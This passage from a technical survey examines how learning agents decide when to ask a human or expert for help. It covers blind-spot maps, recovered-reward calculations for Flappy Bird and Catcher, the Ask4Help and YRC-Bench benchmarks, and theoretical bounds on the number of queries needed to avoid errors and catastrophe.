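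Shihab and colleagues also tried a test in which the goal moved partway through. By then the agent had used almost all its queries, leaving too few to compare ways of responding to the change, so the researchers treat the test as inconclusive. A deployed agent with a fixed allowance could also run out. If it has 100 queries for 10,000 steps and asks at 5 per cent of steps, it will have none left after step 2,000, even if the first ambulance appears at step 6,000. Engineers could hold some queries back, or raise the threshold for asking as the allowance shrinks. Either change would leave the agent to handle more early risks without human help.

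## How much reward a given number of queries recovers

A threshold or an allowance controls how often an agent asks for help, but not how much the help improves its performance. To measure the improvement, Ramakrishnan and colleagues had an oracle answer the agent's queries while the agent played the modified games. Each answer covered one step, and then the agent went back to its own policy.

### Recovered reward

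Recovered reward is the share of the gap between never asking and always asking that a method closes:

$$\rho = \frac{J_{\text{method}} - J_{\text{never}}}{J_{\text{always}} - J_{\text{never}}}$$

Each $J$ is the average total reward of a run. If an agent earns −300 when it never asks, 0 when it always asks and −120 with a map, the map recovers 180 of the 300 units of lost reward, or 60 per cent. A negative share means the agent would have earned more by never asking.

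The measure is unreliable when the gap between never asking and always asking is small. If never asking earns 98 and always asking earns 100, a chance variation of one unit moves the share by 50 percentage points. The measure also fails when the adviser is poor. In the BabyAI experiment by Shihab and colleagues where asking at every step lowered the agent's return, selective asking did better than both never asking and always asking, yet the formula gives it a share of about −73 per cent.

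An average also doesn't show what kind of loss remains. A blind-spot map that recovers half the lost reward may have prevented half the collisions or all the minor delays. The share of reward recovered means little without the query rate, because always asking the human recovers 100 per cent by definition.

### Reward and queries in Flappy Bird

Ramakrishnan and colleagues published the rewards and query rates for Flappy Bird. The shares in the last column were calculated from those rewards, not taken from the paper.

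| Oracle | Source of the map | Reward | Query rate | Recovered reward (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | No map, never asks | −318.77 | 0% | 0% |
| Strict | Demonstrations, mismatches only | −197.84 | 20% | 36% |
| Strict | Demonstrations with review | −151.15 | 25% | 51% |
| Strict | Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | 52% |
| Strict | No map, always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 100% |
| Lenient | No map, never asks | −316.17 | 0% | 0% |
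| Lenient | Demonstrations, mismatches only | −186.46 | 23% | 39% |
| Lenient | Demonstrations with review | −373.46 | 5% | −17% |
| Lenient | Corrections | −125.44 | 14% | 58% |
| Lenient | No map, always asks | 12.66 | 100% | 100% |

Corrections recovered the most reward with either oracle. With a lenient oracle, they recovered 58 per cent while the agent asked at 14 per cent of its steps. With the map built from raw mismatches, the agent asked more often and recovered less reward.

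Even with the best map, the agent earned 138 units less per run than one that always asked, which is more than the penalty for flying high at a copper pipe once.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. An agent that never asks gets no help from either oracle, so the difference of 2.6 units between its two rewards must be random variation. The results with maps probably vary more, because each map also depends on which labels the oracle happened to provide.

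The results from the strict oracle's demonstrations also call for caution. Reviewing these demonstrations should change very few of their labels, yet the map recovered 51 per cent with the review and 36 per cent without it. The algorithm that combines the labels may explain part of this difference, because it can rule out false alarms only when the oracle has judged the agent's actions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe all three results with the strict oracle as similar.

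### The price at which the map is worthwhile

Whether 58 per cent of the reward is worth asking at 14 per cent of steps depends on the cost of a query. Let $K$ be the cost, in units of reward, of asking at every step of a run. If all runs are equally long, the three options with a lenient oracle earn:

| Option | Reward after paying for queries |
|---|---|
| Never ask | −316.17 |
| Use the map built from corrections | −125.44 − 0.14$K$ |
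| Always ask | 12.66 − $K$ |

The map is the best option if $K$ is between about 160 and 1,360. Below that range, the agent should ask at every step, and above it, the agent should never ask. For the map built from raw mismatches, the range is only about 260 to 560.

The lower limit of 160 units is 1.6 times the penalty for flying high, so this map is worth using only if the burden of constantly supervising a whole flight is greater than the harm from one and a half such accidents. If accidents are very serious, a map that misses many of them cannot replace a supervisor. In this game, a threshold that led to more queries would probably have recovered more reward.

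### A simple model of precision and recall

A simple model relates a blind-spot map's accuracy to its benefits. Suppose 10 per cent of the agent's steps are in blind spots, and the map has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.5, both measured over steps. In 1,000 steps, the map flags 90 of the 100 blind-spot steps. It also flags 90 safe steps, because only half its flags are correct. The agent therefore queries a human at 180 steps, or 18 per cent.

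If every blind-spot step loses the same amount on average, and a correct answer removes the loss at that step without affecting any other, the agent recovers 90 per cent of the reward. In general,

$$\text{query rate} = \frac{\text{share of blind-spot steps} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}} \qquad \text{recovered reward} = \text{recall}$$

The blind-spot detector's recall determines how much of the lost reward the agent recovers, and its precision determines how many queries that takes. If precision fell to 0.25, the agent would still recover 90 per cent of the lost reward but would have to query a human at 36 per cent of its steps.

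The F1 score treats precision and recall alike, so maps with very different effects can have the same score. With a map that has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, the agent would ask at about 6 per cent of steps and recover only half the reward. That map's F1 score is 0.64, the same as that of the map in the example.

The model also predicts that an agent that asks at a random 18 per cent of steps would catch 18 per cent of the blind-spot steps and recover 18 per cent of the lost reward. An agent using the map in the example recovers five times as much with the same number of queries.

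Recall is a poor guide to recovered reward if some blind spots are much worse than others. Suppose 90 of the 100 blind-spot steps lose one unit of reward each and the other ten lose 100 each, for a total of 1,090. A map that flags just the 90 small losses has a recall of 0.9 but recovers 8 per cent of the lost reward. A map that flags all ten large losses and 80 small ones has the same recall and recovers 99 per cent.

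### Why Flappy Bird does not fit the model

In the model, a query never lowers the reward, even when it is unnecessary, so the share of lost reward recovered cannot be negative. In Flappy Bird, however, that share was −17 per cent with the reviewed demonstrations from a lenient oracle.

The losses in this game depend on one another, because the bird's height and velocity carry over from one step to the next. Suppose the bird must sink for five steps in a row to get below the danger height at a copper pipe. The oracle tells it to sink whenever it asks, but if the map misses one of the five steps, the bird's own policy sends it back up. With a recall of 0.9 and independent errors, the map catches all five steps only 59 per cent of the time ($0.9^5$). If one answer at any of the five steps were enough, the bird would avoid the danger almost every time. The same recall could therefore recover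 anything from 59 to nearly 100 per cent of the lost reward.

This dependence helps explain why the reviewed map failed. According to Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the review marked the states at the start of the approach as safe, so the bird did not ask there and flew high. It was already in danger by the time it reached states where an answer might have helped.

That explains a reward close to that of never asking, but not one 57 units lower. Occasional answers may have left the bird at heights and speeds its policy handled badly, or kept it in the air longer, where it collected more penalties. A few unusually bad runs may also have lowered the average. The published rewards are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

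### Catcher and the value of asking early

For Catcher, Ramakrishnan and colleagues plotted the agent's reward and query rate against the label budget. With enough mismatch labels from optimal demonstrations, the agent's reward came fairly close to that of an agent that always asks. With corrections from a lenient oracle, it earned more than an agent that never asks, but it made fewer queries and earned less reward than with mismatches. This is the reverse of the ranking in Flappy Bird.

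Corrections did worse in Catcher because they include no labels from the most dangerous positions, and some rounds begin near those positions. More labels of the same kind would not fill this gap. A larger query budget can even reduce the reward, as it did with the careless demonstrators.

The map built from mismatches was a poor classifier, but it led to high reward because the agent queried often, at 28.8 per cent of its steps with 50,000 labels. The earlier hypothetical rounds of Catcher show how much early queries can compensate for a poor map. The paddle starts three steps from the fruit, which now falls for ten steps. If the fruit is bad, the reward at each step equals the paddle's distance from it, with a penalty of 100 whenever the paddle is directly underneath.

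If a map flags the distances with mismatches (three, four and five), every flag is false and both blind spots, at distances one and zero, are missed. The table compares this map with a perfect one over one round with bad fruit and one with good fruit.

| Strategy | F1 score | Reward, bad fruit | Queries, bad fruit | Queries, good fruit | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | – | −797 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
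| Flag distances 3, 4 and 5 | 0 | 53 | 6 | 1 | 96% |
| Flag distances 0 and 1 | 1 | 15 | 4 | 8 | 92% |
| Always ask | – | 85 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

With the inaccurate map, the agent queries the oracle at the start, and the oracle moves the paddle until it is six steps from the bad fruit. The agent then moves one step back toward the fruit, asks again and retreats again, so it never gets close. With the perfect map, the agent gets within one step of the fruit before asking, then stays one to two steps away. It also avoids the penalty, but earns less because it stays closer to the fruit.

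The agent also makes more queries in total with the perfect map. Good and bad fruit look the same, so the agent has to keep querying while it sits under good fruit. With the inaccurate map, it needs only one query in that round, at a distance of three.

The inaccurate map works only because the round starts at a distance where the agent asks. If the paddle starts one step from a bad fruit, the agent never asks and incurs the penalty at all ten steps. The F1 score counts errors in individual states, so it doesn't measure the benefit of early queries that keep the agent out of danger. But measuring the reward can miss blind spots that the agent happened not to reach during the test.

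### Robots that search and tidy

*Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test of how much help an agent needs, using two robot tasks in simulated homes. In one, a robot had to find a type of object, such as an apple, and stop within a metre of it. In the other, it had to return the objects in a room to their places.

Singh and colleagues left each robot's policy unchanged, as the blind-spot method does, and trained a small network to decide at each step whether the robot or an expert should act. The network's input is the robot's memory of the task so far. In the search task, they trained the network by reinforcement learning, with penalties of 10 for failing, 1 for the first request in a run, and 0.01 for each step the expert took. The expert was a program that knew the shortest path to the object. During training, they varied the failure penalty from 1 to 30 and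 gave the network the current value as an input, so a user could later make the robot ask for help more or less often without retraining the network.

In the search task, the robot succeeded 52 per cent of the time alone and 86 per cent of the time when the expert took 13 per cent of the steps. If the expert always succeeded, the recovered share would be 71 per cent, but the true share is higher because noise in the simulator occasionally made the expert fail. Success exceeded 92 per cent when the expert took 17 per cent of the steps. An agent that asked at random needed the expert for 41 per cent of the steps to exceed 90 per cent success.

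For the tidying task, Singh and colleagues published success rates for both never asking and always asking, so the recovered share can be calculated directly:

| Method | Steps taken by the expert | Success rate | Recovered share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Ask at random | 40% | 77.5% | 82% |
| Ask at random | 70% | 89.6% | 96% |
| Ask when the two likeliest actions are close | 48% | 81.4% | 87% |
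| Same, with a looser cutoff | 63% | 89.9% | 97% |
| Ask4Help | 39% | 90.4% | 97% |
| Always ask | 100% | 92.8% | 100% |

Ask4Help needed much less help than the other methods to reach a given success rate. But asking at random still did far better than the simple model predicts, recovering 82 per cent of the lost success with help at 40 per cent of steps. The robots in these tasks tend to get stuck or repeat themselves, and a few steps by an expert may let them do much of the rest alone.

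In the Flappy Bird experiments, the map built from corrections recovered 58 per cent at a query rate of 14 per cent. Ramakrishnan and colleagues did not include an agent that asked at random, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from asking at the right moments and how much from getting help at all.

The share of steps the expert takes can also misrepresent the amount of help, because a low query rate over a long run can take as much human effort as a high rate over a short one. When Singh and colleagues replaced the trained search robot with one that moved at random, the expert's share of the steps rose from 12 to 99 per cent, but its actions per run rose only from 17 to 27. Runs with the random robot were shorter because the expert went almost straight to the object, whereas the trained robot wandered for much longer between requests.

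Ask4Help does not solve the problem of a small label budget. Its network trained for 15 million steps with an expert always available, and it learned from failures that would be unacceptable on a real road. Cutting the training scenes to six lowered success by only two percentage points, but the network still needed a simulator where the relevant failures could happen.

### When people answer the queries

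Singh and colleagues also tested the search robot with 11 people from their own research organisation, who each helped in 10 to 15 runs. They could see the robot's camera view and an overhead plan of the home, and used a keyboard to steer when the robot asked for help. The researchers repeated the same 131 runs with the program as the expert, and with versions of it that replaced some of its actions with random ones.

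| Expert | Steps taken by the expert | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 55.7% |
| People | 12.3% | 81.6% |
| Program | 11.1% | 87.7% |
| Program, 10% random actions | 10.2% | 82.4% |
| Program, 40% random actions | 12.0% | 80.2% |
| Program, 80% random actions | 19.9% | 61.8% |

Help from people produced about 81 per cent of the improvement that the program achieved. The difference is only about eight of the 131 runs, so chance could explain much of it. Many of the failures with human experts happened because the person could see the object and ended the run while the robot was still more than a metre away from it. A clearer display of the distance might have prevented some of these failures.

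The robot's success rate also held up despite many bad answers, staying close to the rate with people even when the program chose 40 per cent of its actions at random. Mistakes may be harder to undo beside a copper pipe or an ambulance than in a home, where a wrong turn is usually easy to reverse.

This experiment shows that people can answer queries in place of a program, at least in a simulated home. The network had already learned from the program when to ask, and the participants only had to steer, so the result does not establish that people can supply the labels for a blind-spot map.

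### Learning when to ask without practising with the expert

Ask4Help's network could practise with the expert before its test. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder case, in which the agent meets both the expert and the difficult version of the task only after training. The journal version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), calls this problem YRC-0. The benchmark, also called YRC-Bench, is named after "yield and request control" because the agent must decide at every step whether it or the expert should act.

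The benchmark covers 19 tasks in three simulators, which involve navigating small grids, playing video games, and moving objects with a robot arm. For example, an agent that has learned to find a key and open a door on a small grid must do the same on a larger one. The experts are programs that were either trained on the harder tasks or written for them.

The score subtracts a penalty for each query from the reward, set as a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 units over 50 steps, it averages 0.2 per step, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the agent loses 0.1 per query. An agent that asks at every step would then have 5 units left, while one that earns 9 units with ten queries would have 8. The benchmark combines the results for several values of $\alpha$ into one score, because users would value an expert's time differently.

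This scale of query penalties suits tasks in which a failing agent earns little or nothing. It would be far too low for Flappy Bird, where always asking earns about 12.7 units per run. Even with $\alpha = 1$, the penalties for constant help would total about 12.7, leaving the agent near zero, well above every map in the Flappy Bird results.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and trained and tested more than 2,600 coordination policies, which decide whether the agent or the expert acts. Some methods ask for help when the agent's action scores suggest low confidence, others use a novelty detector, and one asks at random with a fixed probability. The real expert and the harder tasks are not available for tuning each method's settings, so the researchers tuned them on a substitute. They trained a deliberately weak agent on less of the original training material, used the normal agent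 as its expert, and picked the settings that worked best for this pair.

No method was best on more than three of the 19 tasks. Asking at random with a tuned probability beat more elaborate methods on several tasks. Methods based on the agent's action scores did significantly better than the novelty detector on ten tasks.

The researchers also trained coordination policies by reinforcement learning on the harder tasks, with the expert present, to estimate how much better a method could do. These policies are a near-optimal reference rather than a usable solution. On the robot task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, the weakest reference policy scored 0.83 and the best ordinary method scored 0.73. The gap was larger on the other four robot tasks, but ordinary methods came close to the reference on two of the grid tasks and one video game.

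Danesh and colleagues then looked for the source of the gap. Choosing settings on the real test conditions instead of the substitute made little difference on most tasks. Replacing the candidate policies with the ones from reinforcement learning improved the results substantially on ten tasks. They conclude that simple thresholds are too limited and that agents need richer rules for asking. This may be right, but the replacement policies had also practised with the expert on the harder tasks, so the comparison does not show whether the richer rules or the practice caused the improvement.

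The substitute test may also seem more successful than it is, because the researchers excluded tasks for which they could not create a suitable weak agent, and they report that the substitute worked poorly on many of these. The substitute also requires knowing roughly how well the agent will perform on the new task, which engineers may not know for a real blind spot.

On 15 of the 19 tasks, reference policies given the raw observations did better than those given only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. An agent trained to act alone apparently does not learn to represent when it needs help, which supports giving a blind-spot map its own access to the raw sensor data.

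### Coding agents in 2026

*HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tests whether coding agents based on large language models can judge when to ask for missing information. The agents solved 75 to 89 per cent of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to detect missing or ambiguous information themselves.

Having full information is roughly equivalent to always asking. Even if an agent that never asked would have solved nothing, the 24 per cent that these agents solved represents at most about a third of the benefit of full information. They therefore lost most of the available benefit by failing to judge when to ask. Elfeki and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can narrow this gap.

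A coding agent can often tell from its instructions that a requirement is ambiguous, but the car cannot tell from its observations that a white vehicle might be an ambulance. The benchmark is evidence that capable systems still find it hard to ask at the right time, though it does not test blind-spot maps.

### What the simulated tests leave out

In the original experiments, each oracle judged every action by the same standard. A real supervisor would sometimes miss a danger, change their mind about what is acceptable, or be unable to tell what the agent is about to do. Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave tests with people to future work and expect those tests to have smaller samples and new kinds of noise.

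The label budget is also a poor measure of the time a person would need. At 30 game steps a second, 50,000 labels from demonstrations would take about 28 minutes of play. At three seconds per judgement, reviewing 50,000 actions would take almost 42 hours. A person's attention would probably decline long before the end, while a program's labels stay equally reliable throughout.

Delays in human feedback could cause errors in both the labels and the answers. If a car makes ten decisions a second and a supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react, the correction arrives 15 steps late. The agent would then record it against the wrong state unless it could work out which action had prompted it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but the oracle in their experiments responded immediately. On the road, even a correct answer would be useless if it arrived after the car had passed the ambulance.

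Catcher and Flappy Bird also have small state spaces, so it is easy to collect many labels for each state, which is not possible with camera images. YRC-Bench and Ask4Help use images, but neither tests a map built from a limited number of human labels.

Finally, the query rate counts every query equally and leaves out the switching delay that Hoque and colleagues included in their measure of burden. Ask4Help penalises the first request more than the steps that follow, but it applies the larger penalty only once per run, so later interruptions are penalised no more than continued steering. YRC-Bench uses a fixed penalty for each query, though Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that the real burden varies with the situation and the time. A query is less of a burden to an attentive supervisor than to someone it wakes up, so two agents with the same query rate and recovered reward may place very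 different burdens on the people who help them.

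## How many queries are needed in principle

The experiments measured how many labels and queries particular agents used in particular tasks. Probability theory also gives limits that hold for any agent, and the simplest can be derived in one line of arithmetic.

### How many safe labels are enough

Suppose that 5 per cent of the real situations behind one observed state are dangerous, because one in twenty large white vehicles is an ambulance. A human judges the agent's action in $n$ of these situations, picked independently at random. Each label has a 95 per cent chance of being "acceptable", so the chance that all of them are is $0.95^n$. This falls below 5 per cent when

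$$n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

So 59 labels are needed. With 58, the chance of missing every ambulance is still 5.1 per cent.

The same formula applies to a whole task. If the agent's action is unacceptable in at least 1 per cent of states, the chance that $n$ random labels are all clean is at most $0.99^n$, which falls below 5 per cent at $n = 299$. About 300 clean labels therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent of states are unsafe. If one label in the sample is unacceptable, the same conclusion requires 473 labels. In general, the number of clean labels needed is about 3 divided by the share of unsafe states to be ruled out, so ruling out a danger that appears in one in a thousand states takes about 3,000.

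These guarantees still allow mistakes. An agent that acts unacceptably at just under 1 per cent of its steps makes nearly ten such mistakes in a run of 1,000 steps. Checking 1,000 observed states separately, at 59 labels each, takes 59,000 labels, more than the 50,000 in the Catcher experiments. If all 1,000 were blind spots, each with a 5 per cent share of danger, about 48 would still pass the check.

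Neither calculation is justified for demonstrations, because they are not random samples. Three hundred consecutive video frames behind one white car contain one vehicle, so they provide little more information about ambulances than a single frame. The demonstrator also chooses where to go. In the earlier Catcher example, a good player never stands directly under a bad fruit, so demonstrations never produce a dangerous label from that position, and the danger would still go undetected after a million labels.

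Ross and Bagnell (2010) note in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a learned policy affects which states it will be tested on. Three hundred labels drawn at random from recorded demonstrations would therefore put an upper bound on the share of unsafe states among those the demonstrator visits, but not among those the agent visits.

### Searching among unrelated states

Suppose exactly one of $N$ observed states is a blind spot, each state is equally likely to be it, and one question about a state settles whether it is. Then no rule for choosing $k$ questions, however clever, can find the blind spot with probability above $k/N$.

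Until a question hits the blind spot, every answer is "acceptable", wherever the blind spot is. The rule's questions up to that point could therefore have been listed in advance, and a list of $k$ states contains a randomly placed blind spot with probability at most $k/N$. With 10,000 states, 500 questions give a 5 per cent chance of finding it, and a 95 per cent chance requires 9,500.

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves a related limit for experts who sometimes give wrong answers. The proof uses the star number, roughly the largest number of inputs for which the expert's answer to any one could change while the others stayed almost the same. The bound implies that for some problems with $T$ decisions, any rule that makes fewer than $\sqrt{T}$ queries will make at least $\sqrt{T}$ more errors than the expert's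 preferred policy. In such a problem with a million decisions, any rule that makes fewer than 1,000 queries will make at least 1,000 extra errors.

Finding every blind spot takes fewer queries than there are states only if a label for one state is informative about others. Suppose the 10,000 states are ordered by the size of the vehicle ahead, and all the states above some unknown size are blind spots. Asking about the middle state rules out half the possible boundaries, and each further question about the middle of the remaining range rules out half of those left, so 14 questions locate the boundary exactly.

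That count assumes that one question settles each state. If only 5 per cent of the situations behind a blind spot are dangerous, each of the 14 sizes needs repeated labels. With 110 labels per size, or 1,540 in total, the chance of a mistake anywhere in the search is below 5 per cent. Without the ordering, checking all 10,000 states at 59 labels each would take 590,000 labels.

### Learning an expert's policy from chosen questions

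The halving trick is a simple case of active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a human labels. Applying it to a sequence of decisions is harder because the useful questions are about states the expert would visit. The learner can reach those states only by having the expert choose every action on the way, and each choice counts as a label.

*Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) avoids this cost by using a simulator. Its algorithm, RAIL, starts with any policy and runs it in the simulator to see which states it visits. An active-learning program asks the expert about some of those states and returns a new policy that disagrees with the expert in at most a share $\epsilon$ of the visited states. RAIL repeats this $T$ times, where $T$ is the number of steps in the task. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the final policy earns at most $\epsilon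 T^3$ less than the expert.

The proof bounds the probability that the learner matches the expert, one step at a time. Every policy begins in the same starting states. Even if all the errors of the first round fall on the first step, the first policy matches the expert there with probability at least $1 - T\epsilon$, so it usually reaches the right states for the second step, where the next policy trains. Each round extends the match by one step and reduces its probability by at most $T\epsilon$. After $T$ rounds, the policy matches the expert at every step with probability at least $1 - T^2\epsilon$, and any other run loses at most $T$ units.

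In favourable cases, the number of labels needed to stay within $r$ units of the expert's reward is of the order of

$$T\log\frac{T^3}{r} \;\text{ for RAIL, and }\; \frac{T^3}{r} \;\text{ for recorded demonstrations}$$

With $T = 100$ and $r = 1$, this is about 1,400 labels compared with a million, ignoring constants. In the worst case, where choosing questions doesn't help, RAIL can need $T$ times as many labels as demonstrations.

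The favourable cases require a class of policies with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of states for which the policies can produce every combination of two actions, so it measures how freely actions can vary from state to state. Policies that pull over for every vehicle above some size have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them can pull over for a small vehicle and pass a larger one. The disagreement between policies that fit the answers so far must also shrink quickly as answers accumulate.

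An earlier version, *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (Judah, Fern and Dietterich, 2012), reports a test of a practical variant on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The variant reached the best possible performance after 30 to 35 queries, while following the expert's path took about 100 queries to come close. A program that picked its queries from all possible states did badly because it asked about poles that were already falling and could not be saved.

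A missing feature breaks three of RAIL's assumptions. RAIL assumes that the expert always gives the same answer for the same state, but a human who sees the ambulance gives two different answers for one observed state. It also assumes that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, but no policy that takes only the agent's observations as input can reproduce those two answers. Finally, RAIL picks its questions from simulated states, so it never asks about ambulances if the simulator doesn't include them.

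The 2012 paper extends the guarantee to experts whose policy lies outside the learner's class. The possible loss rises to $(\epsilon^* + \epsilon)T^3$, where $\epsilon^*$ is the smallest error rate the learner can achieve on the least favourable set of states it might visit. If a hidden feature forces an error in one state in a thousand and the task has 100 steps, the guarantee allows a loss of 1,000 units. The total reward cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee does not rule out any loss.

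### Experts who give inconsistent answers

Sekhari and colleagues allow the expert to be inconsistent. In their model, the expert's answer to an observation $x$ is random, with probabilities given by an unknown function $f^*$ from a known class. The margin at $x$ is the gap between the probabilities of the expert's most likely and second most likely answers. If a driver would pull over 90 per cent of the time at $x$ and drive on the other 10 per cent, the margin there is 0.8.

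Their algorithm for single decisions keeps track of every function that fits the answers so far. If all of them favour the same action by a clear enough gap, it takes that action, and otherwise it queries the expert. If the margin is always above $\varepsilon$ and the class $\mathcal{F}$ is finite, the number of queries is at most of the order of

$$\frac{E \log|\mathcal{F}|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $E$ is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest list of inputs in which each answer could still be a surprise given the earlier ones. For linear models it grows with the number of features. For unrelated states it can be almost as large as the number of candidate functions, and the bound then allows about as many queries as blind search. Reducing the margin from 0.8 to 0.1 multiplies the bound by 64.

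The proof relies on $f^*$ very likely being among the functions not yet ruled out. If it is, then whenever those functions all agree, the agent chooses the expert's preferred action, so it makes errors only at steps where it queries. Each error at a clear margin means the prediction was off by more than $\varepsilon$, which can happen only a limited number of times with a good regression method. The eluder dimension limits how often the remaining functions can disagree enough to trigger a query.

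Sekhari and colleagues extend the result to tasks with many steps, counting unclear margins only in states that the expert's preferred policy would visit. They argue that requiring clear answers everywhere would be unrealistic, since a human driver may be confident on familiar roads but unsure in an emergency. They also prove that for some tasks with $H$ steps, the number of recorded demonstrations needed from an inconsistent expert grows like $2^H$, which is over a million when $H$ is 20.

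A hidden feature can satisfy this model, with alarming results. Suppose each large white vehicle independently has a 10% chance of being an ambulance. The human pulls over for ambulances and drives past the rest, but the agent can't distinguish them, so to the agent the human looks like an expert who says "drive on" with probability 0.9. The margin is 0.8, large enough that the algorithm soon stops querying and drives past every large white vehicle. It still meets its guarantee, because its guarantee is relative to a policy that always takes the expert's most likely action for each observation, and that policy also drives past every ambulance.

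The weakness is the theorem's standard of comparison, which favors the most likely answer even when another answer would lose less on average. If there is a 10% chance of an ambulance, passing one loses 100 units, and pulling over needlessly loses 1, then driving on loses 10 units on average and pulling over loses 0.9, even though driving on is more likely to be correct. The algorithm's estimated probabilities would still be useful in the query rule that weighs the chance of failure against the loss, but the theorem does not cover that use.

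### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

Counting errors is also the wrong measure if a single error can be irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps. A risk of 0.1 per cent per step leaves a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps, so a small average risk is not good enough.

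The agent never observes the payoffs. It can only ask a mentor, who shows the action that a fixed policy prescribes. Plaut and colleagues want the agent's chance of survival to approach the mentor's as $T$ grows, while the share of steps with a query falls towards zero. The mentor need not be perfect, but the guarantee is of little use if the mentor is also likely to cause a catastrophe.

To decide when it can act alone, the agent needs some link between situations. The paper's assumption is called local generalization. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $\mu(x,y)$ is the payoff of action $y$ for input $x$, then for any two inputs

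$$\left|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \leq L\,\|x-x'\|$$

In situation $x$, using the mentor's advice for a similar situation $x'$ adds little risk. If $L = 0.5$ and the two situations are 0.02 apart, it adds at most one percentage point.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the query rate falls to zero, there are problems in which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor never does. The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other action is slightly risky, most of all in the middle of the section. Asking the mentor in one section gives no information about the others.

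With a million steps, 10,000 sections, $L = 1$ and 1,000 queries, at least 9,000 sections never receive a query, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but about 450,000 of them leave the agent with a roughly 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving. This result depends on the number of sections. With fewer than 1,000, the agent could ask in all of them. With a million, local generalization would make the risk from each mistake so small that an agent would have about a 78 per cent chance of surviving even if it were wrong at every step.

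The positive result adds the assumptions that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension and that the inputs do not concentrate too heavily on a few points. If the class also has finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition, any sequence of inputs is allowed. The coin-toss example violates the VC condition because its VC dimension grows with the number of sections.

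The algorithm then queries the mentor in two cases. It queries at random with a small probability and uses the answers to favour policies that match the mentor's, which limits the number of wrong actions. It also queries when the current input is far from every stored input for which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take, which limits the risk of each wrong action. Multiplying these two limits gives a limit on the total extra risk that shrinks as $T$ grows. The number of queries stays limited because a bounded space can hold only so many inputs that are far apart.

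### When actions have lasting effects

In the 2024 guarantee, the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) drops this condition and lets the agent's actions determine where it goes next, with no resets. The paper illustrates the difficulty with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, an agent can't tell which is which until it is too late.

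They prove that with a mentor, the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's while its query rate again falls to zero. Surprisingly, avoiding catastrophe is enough to prove this. The agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour does not depend on them, and the earlier guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. They can therefore choose payoffs afterwards that represent the chance of moving to particular states, and use the guarantee to limit how far the agent's path departs from the mentor's. They report that earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of states, where an agent could eventually ask about every one.

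The query rate falls very slowly if the inputs have many dimensions. With $n$ dimensions, the number of queries grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ in the 2024 result and $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ in the 2025 one. Over a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, these formulas give:

| Dimensions of the input | Queries, 2024 bound | Queries, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 373,000 | 178,000 |
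| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |

With ten dimensions, halving the query rate in the 2025 bound takes about four million times as many steps. These bounds are upper limits, so an agent might need far fewer queries in practice, but they don't guarantee a low query rate for a robot with a camera.

Blind spots caused by a missing feature violate local generalization. The agent receives the same input for the ambulance and the white car, so the distance between them is zero. Whatever the value of $L$, the assumption then requires the mentor's advice for the white car to be exactly as safe beside the ambulance, which it is not.

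Plaut and colleagues note that the inputs can be any encoding of the situation, even one the agent does not know. An encoding that included the siren would satisfy the assumption. But the agent must still be able to measure how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about, and without a microphone it would measure no distance between a situation with the siren and the same situation without it. They also prove that without the assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible in general.

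The agents in the 2019 hand-off experiments come closer to meeting the condition, because their observations included the feature they had learned to ignore. A distance computed from all the observed features would separate ambulances from cars. But every red tree would also count as unfamiliar, so the agent would waste queries on roads it could handle.

### Why the queries do not stop

A blind-spot map is easier to learn than the human's policy. The right action beside a large white vehicle depends on something the agent cannot observe, but the agent can learn that this observed state is a blind spot without that information. If the problem has enough structure, a finite number of labels can therefore be enough to learn the map.

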